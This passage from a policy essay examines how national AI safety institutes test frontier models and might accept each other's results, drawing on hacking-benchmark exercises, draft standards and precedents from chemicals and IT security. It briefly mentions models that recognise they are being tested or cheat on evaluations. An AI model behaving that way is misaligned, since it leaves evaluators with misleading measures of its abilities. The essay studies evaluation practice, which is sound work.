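### What changed the hacking scores

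In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, Model E and Model F, on two public sets of security puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). Agents had ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams checked that their set-ups matched, then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of puzzles affected the results most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. A standard that fixed every technical setting but let each country choose its own tasks would leave the largest source of variation uncontrolled.

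Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. The teams tried only two alternative prompts and their margins of error were wide, so this result is consistent with the pilot, where prompting seemed to matter a great deal. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. In AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, however, the model was still making progress at 100 million tokens. If the institutes had written a limit of 2.5 million into a standard in 2025, it would have been more than enough for Models E and F but far too low for a model released a year later.

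In Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis, the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, affected only Model E, whose success fell at high temperatures. Their list of key findings mistakenly names Model F, and AISI's summary repeats the error. The models probably differed because Model F had two other settings that restricted it to likely words and Model E did not, so the same temperature produced different amounts of randomness in each.

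Agents succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half the Intercode tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F). Testers who run each task once could therefore easily get different scores by chance. They also have to choose how to count repeated attempts. A task that an agent solves once in ten tries contributes 10% to an average, but counts as solved under "pass@10", which requires only one success in ten. The average is more informative about a model that has to work reliably, while pass@10 is closer to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

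### The guidance of July 2026

The Network's members tried to settle some of these choices in their *Best Practice* guidance, published in July 2026 and based partly on an American draft. It covers automated tests, in which a program or an AI model scores the answers. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses.

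Suppose a government hires an evaluator to find out how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The evaluator first writes down the test's purpose and the ability it should measure, including any parts of that ability it will not cover. The evaluator then surveys existing tests, reads some of their questions, and checks that they are not too easy or too hard for the model and are not already in its training data.

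The protocol comes next. It is the full set of procedures for prompting, running and scoring. The Network lets prompts vary but requires scoring to always stay comparable, so evaluators use the same criteria, marking scheme and graders for every model. Otherwise a difference between two scores may reflect the graders, as it did in the Japanese set of 400 answers. Prompts and settings should stay the same in a test of how well a particular prompt works on different models. A test of what a model can do may need different ones for each model, because a prompt that works well on one may work poorly on another.

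The evaluator sets aside two to five questions to explore by hand, in addition to those for tuning prompts and the unseen ones for the final score. The evaluator also records which settings they tried and why they discarded some, and gives the code a version number so anyone can trace a score to the exact test that produced it.

The evaluator starts with small runs to catch faults before running the whole test. The evaluator needs to keep complete logs for both the model and any AI judge, and to record which company hosts the model, since the same model can have different abilities on different hosts. Throughout, the evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures, looks for cheating and for signs that the model recognises the test, and investigates any large discrepancy with the developer's published score. A small first run and a look at the failed answers might well have caught Singapore's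 problem in the pilot.

The rule on prompting makes convergence harder. On SQuAD2.0, the three institutes used the same scoring measure but different prompts, which the guidance allows when the aim is to find out what a model can do. All three could therefore follow the guidance and still report scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. Thresholds for dangerous abilities also depend on what a model can do, so the Network does not require uniform prompts for those tests either. Countries could instead agree on how much effort to spend on elicitation, or use the highest valid score from any institute. Using the highest score suits a dangerous ability better than averaging would, but it also favours lucky runs and undetected cheating, so the other institutes would need to check that score.

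Careful elicitation also makes the final score less precise. An evaluator who follows the Network's suggested split keeps about a quarter of Intercode's 79 tasks, or about 20, for the final score. If a model solves half of them and each task is counted once, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for all 79 tasks. The Network calls the split a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each group matters more than the share. Larger tests would reduce the problem, but difficult hacking tasks are expensive to write.

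Besides agents and the interpretation of results, the guidance leaves out how to build new tests, red-teaming (attacks on a model's safeguards), tests that need specialist experts, and propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also leaves out "open-world" evaluations and studies of human uplift, which measure how much a model helps a person do something.

Most of the evidence about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability falls outside this scope. AISI used a simulated network to test an agent, OpenAI used planted targets to test a propensity, and deciding whether Astra was "Critical" required interpretation. The members have agreed in most detail on tests that resemble exams, but many decisions about frontier models depend on other kinds of evidence.

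The Network says it left out agents because testing them raises extra questions about reliability, tools and isolated test environments. It adds that many of its practices apply to agents anyway and refers readers to more specialised guidance. It gives no reason for leaving out interpretation, the stage at which testers say what a score means for safety. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, on the members' meeting in December 2025, suggests that part of the difficulty is scientific. The members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the underlying models, but had no settled method. Participants also left open whether every evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

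### The American and ISO drafts

The Network built on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that evaluate, build or use AI. CAISI, the American institute, published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's guidance still cited this first draft in July.

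NIST AI 800-2 has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Its last section goes further than the Network's guidance, though analysing a score is not the same as deciding whether it shows that a model is too dangerous. CAISI expects to write more guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

Singapore is taking a more formal route through ISO and IEC, where it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8. The standard would set out common ways to test generative AI, including benchmarks and red-teaming. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the aim is to make results easier to reproduce and compare across organisations and countries. The ISO/IEC committee on AI considered the proposal at its meeting in Singapore in April 2026. More than 35 national bodies took part, including China's, so the project reaches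 further than the Network.

It is also at an early stage. Work began on 12 September 2025, according to *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. In mid-2026, ISO still listed the document as an approved work item with a working group draft. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, which would put publication between March 2027 and September 2028. The document builds on a companion about red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, which ISO/IEC registered in April 2025 and had not finished by the spring of 2026.

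Both documents will be technical specifications rather than full standards. The scope of 42119-8 is "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, which fits chatbots better than agents attacking a network, but unlike the Network's guidance, it is meant to cover red-teaming and how to interpret results. ISO and IEC have already finished a broader technical report, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026). Because it only gives an overview, two laboratories could both follow it without running the same test.

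### Would everyone miss the same thing?

When testers all use the same test, its faults may affect all their results. In the hacking exercise, for example, the instructions for one Intercode task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable agents might have worked around these faults, but the scores probably understated what both models could do.

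Uniform scoring can also lead every institute to make the same mistakes. If they had all used the AI judge from the language exercise, they would all have missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable Japanese answers. The Network suggests having people check a sample of verdicts and using several AI judges. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and in the agent exercise both judges were more lenient than people in most languages. The human check is therefore the more important safeguard.

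Developers can also train for a test that everyone uses, deliberately or not. In October 2026 the US company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it with CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale's Max Fenkell argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, learning the test better than the underlying skill. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Network also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of overfitting.

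One reply to the objection is that testers can share a method while using different questions. NIST is trying versions of this. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 programme that applies common metrics and scoring to hidden datasets, which outside experts can contribute. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) covers an August draft from NIST that offers a common four-stage method for building customised tests.

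Using different questions adds sampling error when two institutes compare scores. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across all similar questions. Institutes with different questions can agree only on the second, which each has to estimate from a sample. Suppose each draws 100 questions at random from the same large pool, and the model can answer half the pool. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 7 points, so a gap of up to 14 points could plausibly be due to chance. To reduce that 14-point margin to 5 points, each institute would need about 770 questions.

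Even this calculation holds only if the institutes draw their questions from a common pool. If they write their own, one set may be harder, as Cybench was harder than Intercode. A partial solution is for each institute to run a small shared set alongside a larger private one. If scores differ on the shared questions, the likely cause is the set-up, and the institutes can compare logs as they did in the pilot. If scores match on the shared questions but differ on the private ones, the institutes need to examine the private questions.

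Private questions protect against leaked answers and faulty items, but not against a flaw in the method the institutes share. Exam questions reveal little about whether an agent can break into a company's network, even if every institute writes its own set. Simulated networks without human defenders don't show how a model copes with people trying to stop it, however many networks are tested. At least some institutes have to use a different kind of test to find such gaps.

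## Accepting results from another country's tests

Institutes that deliberately run different tests gain little from doing so unless each can use the others' results. A regulator that receives a foreign report on a model's hacking ability can treat it as background reading, rely on it instead of testing again, or promise in advance to rely on every such report. Compatibility therefore comes in degrees, which the table ranks from shared definitions up to mutual recognition.

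| Step | What a state accepts | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The meaning of terms such as "attempt" | Whether to test at all |
| Common report format | A list of facts that every report contains | Whether to believe the report |
| Compatible test software | Tasks and logs that it can open and rerun | Which tests to run |
| Mapping table | That two sets of requirements overlap | Whether meeting one satisfies the other |
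| One-sided acceptance | Foreign results that it considers equivalent | When to stop accepting them |
| Mutual recognition | All foreign results within an agreed scope | Its own threshold, and whether to allow release |

### Words, reports, software and mapping tables

A success rate of 50% may be an average over all attempts or a pass@10 score, which counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A regulator who does not know which definition the tester used cannot apply a threshold to the figure. According to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, different bodies define AI risks and robustness with different terms and methods, and nobody yet knows how much this will matter in practice.

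With a common report format, the regulator would at least know which definition applied. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the Network, proposes what to include. Evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the kind of use it represents, the method, the exact model version and settings, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflict of interest. If an AI model judged the answers, they should also state its version, the prompt it received, and how far people checked its judgments.

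In one of ISED Canada's examples, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a foreign regulator requires safeguards at 80%, this result does not settle whether the model has reached the threshold, although it would look conclusive if the report gave only the 83%. The regulator may reasonably want a larger test.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about making weapons or a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Others lose their value once they are public, because developers may train on them. ISED Canada suggests different reports for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. This is sensible, but the public version will often have too little detail for a foreign regulator to check the results. Members of the Network could get the confidential version, while China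 might have to rely on the public one.

Shared software would let a regulator rerun a test as well as read about it. In 2024, AISI released its open-source testing software, Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released a toolkit called Moonshot. An Inspect test combines a dataset, a procedure for prompting the model or running the agent, and a scoring method, and Inspect logs each run. Moonshot packages the dataset, prompt template and metric as a "recipe". A converter between the two would have to carry over all of these parts and the settings. If it kept the questions but lost the limit on answer length, it could recreate the kind of gap that the institutes had to debug in their 2024 pilot.

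A mapping table, often called a crosswalk, shows which requirements in one framework correspond to those in another. In 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one that matches NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that has followed one framework can see which parts of the other it has already covered. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither government promised to treat work done under one as compliance with the other.

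Mapping one country's rules to another's is easiest when the rules are vague. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI in 2024, Howell and Ifayemi compared the documentation requirements of eight AI policy frameworks. They found few serious conflicts, but only because the frameworks had little detail on what the documents should contain, and they expected inconsistencies to appear as governments added it. A table matching countries' tests would have the same weakness. It could match one country's "test of hacking ability" with another's even if the first used the Intercode puzzles and the second used Cybench, on which the same model did far worse.

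Official tables for comparing binding rules are also scarce. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, October 2025) reported that companies had no such table for comparing requirements across US states and other countries. It also found several potentially incompatible certification frameworks with no mutual recognition agreements between them.

One-sided acceptance, where one country accepts another's test results without requiring the same in return, is the first step that can replace a country's own test. It does not require the other country's consent, and it may be the only option a country without a testing institute can afford. Mutual recognition is a standing promise by both countries to accept each other's results. This promise is harder to make because neither country knows what results the other will send, but governments have made such promises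 for chemicals and IT security.

### Chemical safety: accepting the data but not the decision

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its system of Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide in Germany and Japan, and commissions a laboratory in Germany to study the pesticide's toxicity. If the laboratory follows an OECD test guideline and the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, Japan has to accept the study. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) makes this duty legally binding, but each country interprets the results for itself.

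Under the rules set out in a questions-and-answers document from the OECD (2015), Japan cannot ask the company to repeat the study. It can ask for different tests if it needs more information or the results are confusing, and it can still ban the pesticide. If the study measures a hazard that Japan does not normally consider, Japan decides whether to use the data.

The system began after some governments discovered in the 1970s that laboratories had submitted false studies. The OECD countries responded with common rules on how laboratories plan, record and archive their work. National inspectors visit the laboratories and audit individual studies by comparing the raw data with the final report. A team of two or three inspectors from other countries normally visits each national inspection programme every ten years and watches a full inspection.

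The binding rules on national inspection came only in 1989, eight years after OECD countries promised to accept each other's data. The OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) states that inspection procedures must be similar and that "comparability of their quality and rigour" is also essential. A country can ask another to audit a particular study and can send its own people to attend. A country from outside the OECD that wants to join must first accept the other participants' data, but they don't have to accept its data until the OECD has evaluated its inspectors. Seven non-members have completed this process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

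The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* cites a 2019 analysis that found net savings of about €309 million a year from a programme in which countries accept each other's chemical safety tests. About €207 million comes from avoiding repeat tests of pesticides, €61 million from biocides such as disinfectants, and €45 million from new industrial chemicals. The programme costs a little over €8 million a year to run. Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million, so avoiding one repeat would more than cover the programme's annual cost.

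The savings depend on a guess about how much foreign data regulators would reject without the system. The OECD used surveys of the companies to estimate that a second country would reject 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides, and 30% of the data on industrial chemicals. If the true figure for pesticides were 10%, the saving on pesticide tests would be about €59 million instead of €207 million. However, the OECD left out the cost of delays in getting products to market, which industry sources believe could be as large as the cost of repeat tests. By the same estimates, regulators would have accepted about two thirds of foreign data without any binding promise, perhaps because many of them wanted much the same information.

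### IT security: recognising only what everyone can do well

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and chips. A developer hires a laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Governments that have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise one another's certificates. Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

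Many participants accept certificates but don't issue them. At the last announced count, in March 2023, 18 countries had schemes that issued certificates. The five countries that joined between December 2024 and August 2025 all joined as "certificate consuming" participants. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019, after its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole and that few developers wanted British certificates. The UK still recognises foreign certificates, so one-sided acceptance can last within a mutual arrangement.

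Common Criteria has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL 1 to EAL 7). At higher levels, evaluators examine more of the product's design and look for weaknesses that a more capable attacker could exploit. Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* describes how the participants used to recognise certificates up to EAL 4. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to EAL 2. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, gives the main exception, which is for products evaluated strictly against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that an international group has written for one type of product.

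The participants lowered the limit because they had not kept evaluations equally rigorous. The evaluation company atsec complained in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that the Common Criteria Management Committee had failed to establish a common and sufficiently high standard. Some nations had apparently stopped trusting others' certificates at the earlier levels. The company had a commercial interest in how the rules changed, but the committee's own *Vision Statement* pointed to the same problem. It called for more standardised requirements to make results comparable and reproducible, and for recognition at the "achievable common level".

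More thorough evaluations depend more on the evaluator's skill and judgement, so a weak laboratory's certificate is more misleading at a high level than at a low one. A smaller group of countries can sometimes accept each other's certificates at higher levels. Under SOG-IS, an older European agreement, governments recognised certificates up to EAL 4 in general and up to EAL 7 for smart cards and similar devices, which a few experienced laboratories evaluated.

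The 2014 arrangement also has an exceptions clause, which lets a participant decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with the participant's own law, international law or EU law. A government considering a product for protecting classified information can refuse to rely on the certificate for that use while accepting it for others.

### Six conditions, and how far AI testing meets them

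The two systems cover very different products, but both contain the same six elements.

| Condition | Chemical data | IT security certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Common purpose | Assess risks to health and the environment | Give buyers confidence in a product's security |
| Defined scope | Laboratory and field studies under OECD guidelines | EAL 2 and below, or a collaborative profile |
| Accredited testers | Laboratories that pass national inspections | Laboratories that a national scheme approves |
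| Peer checks | Foreign inspectors visit each national programme | Foreign experts assess each issuing scheme |
| A way to suspend trust | Authorities can reject studies and remove laboratories | Certificates move to an archive after five years unless extended |
| Safeguard clause | A country can require other tests or ban the product | A country can decline certificates for classified uses |

Frontier AI testing does not yet have a common purpose. Chemical regulators mostly want to know whether to allow a product on the market, and they need the data before they decide. In AI, the EU AI Office supervises companies under a law, the American institute tests under voluntary agreements, and AISI also does research. AISI published its result for GPT-6 Astra three months after OpenAI had decided how to release the model. A regulator that had to decide in September could not have used a report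 published in December.

A workable agreement could start with the Network's members accepting each other's results from automated tests in which each question has one right answer, since they already have common guidance for these tests and have practised them together. Such an agreement would resemble recognition at EAL 2. It would leave out simulated attacks on company networks because they depend heavily on the tester's skill, even though they currently provide some of the strongest evidence about dangerous models.

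No inspectorate recognised by several countries accredits laboratories to test frontier models, but the OECD's laboratory principles suggest how one might work. They require a named study director, a written plan, complete raw data, and quality assurance staff who did not carry out the study. Because the principles do not prescribe particular scientific methods, the OECD considers them suitable even for types of test that nobody had thought of when it wrote them. An inspector could check most of these requirements at an AI testing company without deciding which hacking test is best.

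The Network's joint exercises are the closest thing to peer checks. They exposed faults, including a scoring method that had lowered a model's score by more than six percentage points. But an exercise shows how institutes perform on a test they have planned together and know that others will examine, whereas the OECD's visits cover how a country supervises ordinary work. The United States took no part in the second and third exercises, so its methods for testing agents have not gone through even this check.

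AISI disclosed the misconfigured router in its report. If other governments had already relied on the result, they would have needed a way to suspend trust in it. Somebody would have had to warn them, and each would have needed a rule on whether the result still counted. Under the OECD's guidance, national authorities should consider warning their foreign counterparts when serious faults may have affected a study. The Network can recommend a similar procedure but cannot bind its members to it.

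Governments can currently refuse any foreign test result because none has promised to accept one. In a recognition agreement, the difficulty will be writing a national security exception that still leaves useful results covered. Common Criteria can exclude classified uses because most certified products also have ordinary ones. But the most important frontier AI tests concern weapons and hacking, which governments treat as national security matters from the start. If each government could refuse any result that touched on security, the agreement would spare companies from repeating the routine tests but not the expensive ones.

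### What trade law and the EU AI Act allow

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, already calls for some of these steps. When a government writes a mandatory rule for a product, it must base the rule on the relevant international standard if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as national security, human health and safety, or the prevention of deceptive practices. The agreement also requires governments to consider accepting foreign rules as equivalent when they achieve the same aims.

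Article 6 requires governments to accept foreign conformity assessments, including test results, "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own. But the government must first be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. It can ask for proof of the testers' competence, such as accreditation, and may accept results only from particular bodies. The agreement encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition but does not oblige them to reach it. A country that doubts a foreign AI laboratory's competence therefore has a strong legal defence for refusing its results as long as no accreditation exists.

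A document from an international group does not always count as an international standard under WTO rules. In a 2012 dispute over American labels for dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an organization that admitted new countries only by invitation did not qualify, because it was not open to all WTO members. The Network has ten members, so its guidance would probably fail on the same ground. The ISO process is slower, but a finished ISO/IEC document on testing generative AI would have a much better claim to legal status as an international standard.

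The agreement may not apply to frontier models. It covers goods but not services, and most customers use the leading models over the internet, which looks more like buying a service. Open-weight models that people download are harder to classify. A separate WTO agreement covers services, and it allows but does not require governments to recognise foreign standards and licences for service suppliers.

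The EU AI Act lets foreign bodies assess AI systems under narrow conditions. Some high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices, need approval from a "notified body", an organisation designated by an EU country to check compliance. Under Article 39, a body from outside the EU can do this work only if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the same requirements as EU bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

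This route does not cover frontier models as such, because the Act has no notified-body approval for general-purpose models. Their developers have to evaluate them, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts. A foreign institute's report could inform the AI Office's judgement, but no laboratory, foreign or European, can issue a certificate that settles whether a model complies. Another obstacle, as the ICC notes, is that international standards remain voluntary in the EU unless the European standards bodies adopt them. The ICC, which represents businesses, wants mutual recognition and, wherever possible, regional standards identical to international ones.

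### Does compatibility really avoid the question of values?

Compatibility looks like the realistic goal because it lets each country keep its own view of acceptable risk. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, calling for coherent rules that respect national priorities instead of completely uniform ones. The chemicals system is good evidence for this approach. Under a binding agreement, countries that ban a pesticide and countries that allow its sale have used the same toxicity studies for 45 years.

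However, the countries in that system had more in common than a test method. The OECD lists its members' generally similar approach to assessing chemicals among the four main drivers of their cooperation. They also trusted one another's inspectors with commercially sensitive files. China takes part in neither the chemicals system nor the Common Criteria arrangement, though it is a major producer of both chemicals and IT equipment. The two precedents therefore show that countries can recognize one another's results while making different decisions about risk, but they provide little evidence that rivals can do so.

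Even a purely technical agreement needs a shared view of which mistakes are worse. A test can wrongly clear a dangerous model or wrongly flag a harmless one, and more effort on elicitation makes the first mistake rarer. A government that cares most about the cost to developers may consider a day of testing adequate, while another wants a month. The two can exchange results even if they disagree about the threshold, but if they disagree about how thorough testing must be, the government that wants a month has good reason to reject the other's tests.

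This disagreement invites the forum shopping that Roberts and Ziosi warn of, in which developers choose the easiest tester. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) expect consistent rules to help prevent it, but accepting other countries' results would encourage it if some countries' tests were less rigorous than others'. Howell and Ifayemi similarly warn against aligning countries on a lowest common denominator.

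Letting developers choose which laboratory's result to submit makes a dangerous model more likely to pass, even if all the testers are honest and equally good. Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model because its choice of tasks, its settings or bad luck put the measurement below the threshold. If a developer can try five laboratories and submit only the best result, and the laboratories' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten laboratories, it is 65%. Adding countries to a recognition agreement would then make everyone less safe, even if no country lowered its standards.

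Chemical companies also choose and pay their laboratories, and the fraud of the 1970s shows what can happen when nobody checks the work. The OECD responded by standardizing test methods and having records inspected. Laboratories under its system also keep a master schedule of their studies, which could help an inspector find one that a company had abandoned after an unwelcome result. AI testers could go further and register each test in a shared list before starting it. If a developer then submitted only one result out of ten, the regulator would see the other nine as well.

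Countries can also agree on how much effort testing requires without agreeing on the tasks. France and Germany each have a scheme that certifies IT products after an evaluation of fixed length, and they recognise each other's certificates. The *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, commits participants to providing a "consistent and comparable level of assurance" and to continuing to discuss each other's technical judgement. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum computing budget and number of expert hours. Testers could still differ in skill, but they would be less likely to miss a dangerous ability through lack of effort.

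A regulator can also treat high and low scores differently. If a foreign tester's logs show a model breaking into a well-defended network, the regulator only has to rule out cheating and faults in the set-up to conclude that the model can do it, whatever the tester's reputation. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the tester may have used a poor prompt or stopped too early. Governments could therefore accept evidence of danger from almost any tester who provides full logs, and accept evidence of safety only from testers whose rigour they have checked. A developer would then gain nothing by going to a lenient tester. But this policy would avoid fewer repeat tests than accepting all foreign results, because developers most want other countries to accept evidence of safety.

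## Agreeing on what counts as safe

Governments that trust each other's testers can still disagree about whether to allow a model's release. Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, receive the same report on a new model. Testers that both countries trust asked the model 100 questions about why experiments with viruses fail and how to fix them. People usually learn this by working in a laboratory, and not knowing it is one of the obstacles to an amateur making a biological weapon. The model answered 64 questions correctly, and Northland permits its release while Southland forbids it.

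The two governments may disagree about which harms to test for, how much risk is acceptable, or who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear.

### Three ways to disagree about one score

Northland may not consider biological weapons a matter for AI testing. If it relied on controls over laboratory supplies and tested AI models only for hacking, it would never block a model because of its score on the virus questions.

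Even if both countries test for biological misuse, they can differ over how much risk is acceptable. Let p be the extra probability of a biological attack if the model is released, L the loss from an attack, and B the benefit of release. A government that weighs expected losses against benefits forbids release when pL > B, which is the same as p > B/L. Suppose experts in both countries think a score of 64 means p is 0.1%. Northland judges that an attack would be 500 times as bad as losing the model's benefits, so it accepts a risk of up to 1/500, or 0.2%, and permits release. Southland judges that an attack would be 5,000 times as bad, so it accepts only 0.02% and forbids release.

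The countries could also reach opposite decisions even if they had the same values. Both might accept a risk of 0.2%, but Southland's experts might put p at 1% instead of 0.1%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Experts who think these are hard to obtain will give a lower estimate. Research can narrow a disagreement about p, but not one about how bad an attack would be compared with losing a useful model. It is hard to tell which kind of disagreement two governments have, because nobody can yet confidently derive p from a test score.

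Even if the countries agreed on a threshold of 70%, they could still reach opposite decisions. If a model answers 64 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 73%, so the test doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Northland would permit release, because its regulator has to show that a model is above the threshold to block it. Southland would block release, because the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. More testing could settle the dispute. If the model answered 64% of 400 questions correctly, the interval would be about 59% to 69%, and both countries would permit release.

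Real positions on the burden of proof differ in much the same way. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based safety group Concordia AI, argued for the precautionary principle, under which a serious but uncertain danger is reason enough to act. American federal policy is closer to Northland's. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Under such a scheme, a developer does not have to prove anything before releasing a model.

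### Value judgements inside the test

The threshold involves values, and so does the score of 64, because the score depends on which harms and attackers the testers worried about.

The laboratory chose questions about viruses because it feared an epidemic. Testers more worried about a poisoning would have asked about chemicals, and the same model might have scored 40 or 85. The laboratory also chose to test practical know-how, which matters most to amateurs because trained biologists already have it. Testers who feared trained biologists would have asked the model to help design something new. The Frontier Model Forum's threshold also reflects a choice, though a reasonable one, to focus on help for low-skilled attackers.

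Marking involves a similar choice. Suppose the laboratory marked another 15 of the model's answers wrong because each was missing one step but was otherwise right. An amateur would probably be stuck without that step, but a biologist could fill it in, so marking these answers either right or wrong would not be a technical error. If the laboratory had marked them right, the score would have been 79 and both countries would have forbidden release.

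A threshold can also look more scientific than it is, because deciding where danger begins takes judgement. The two countries might have chosen 70 because that is what professional virologists score on average, but a model that scores 50 might already give an amateur dangerous help. Governments also have to decide what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The Forum recommends using its threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, so a model that crosses it could still reach the market.

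### What experts on fairness standards found

In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi examined how well formal standards bodies handle questions of this kind, using 50 interviews about standards to make language models fairer. They interviewed people who use standards and people in rival organisations as well as standards writers, because the writers have an interest in producing more standards. The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, but described four difficulties.

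Few organisations adopt the standards, though ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, is an exception. Safety institutes and industry groups publish similar documents, and interviewees said they felt overwhelmed by the number of options. Governments could require companies to follow a standard, or customers could demand certificates. But developers change their models so often that a certificate may soon lose its value, and because so many industries use the same models, few customers are powerful enough to insist on one.

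Standards bodies are also poorly equipped to settle questions of value, because their procedures require members to argue on technical grounds. One ISO/IEC report avoids the issue by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. Setting a numerical threshold doesn't settle the question of value either. Under the American four-fifths rule, an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. A hiring model that shortlists 50% of men and 42% of women has a ratio of 84% and passes. One interviewee said deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

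Small companies, civil society groups and poorer countries often lack the time and money to take part in writing standards. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid corporate experts spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, but a multinational company can influence several votes by placing staff on several national committees.

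The last difficulty is speed. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, but these are still slow compared with AI development, and they involve less scrutiny, so companies can shape the rules more easily. Wider participation slows the work further, since newcomers sometimes reopen nearly settled questions. The existing methods for measuring bias still mostly suit systems that sort people into categories, such as "interview" and "reject", rather than language models, which write text that can be unfair in many more ways.

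Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, which are already well understood, and leave "leading-edge" technical issues to faster partners such as safety institutes and industry consortia. For the virus test, an ISO standard could require a developer to define the danger, keep full records and have someone independent review the result. A safety institute would write the 100 questions and replace them when necessary. Standards bodies and safety institutes would need to work together more closely, since the study found that links between them were weak at the time.

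Newer groups could also take over completely, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when it displaced ISO in writing internet standards. Roberts and Ziosi reject this option because internet companies needed common standards for their networks to work at all, whereas AI developers can build working systems without them.

Their division of labour deals with the problem of speed better than the problem of values. Whoever writes the 100 questions also decides which attacker to guard against and how to mark an incomplete answer. If a small technical team makes these decisions quickly, fewer outsiders will have a chance to object.

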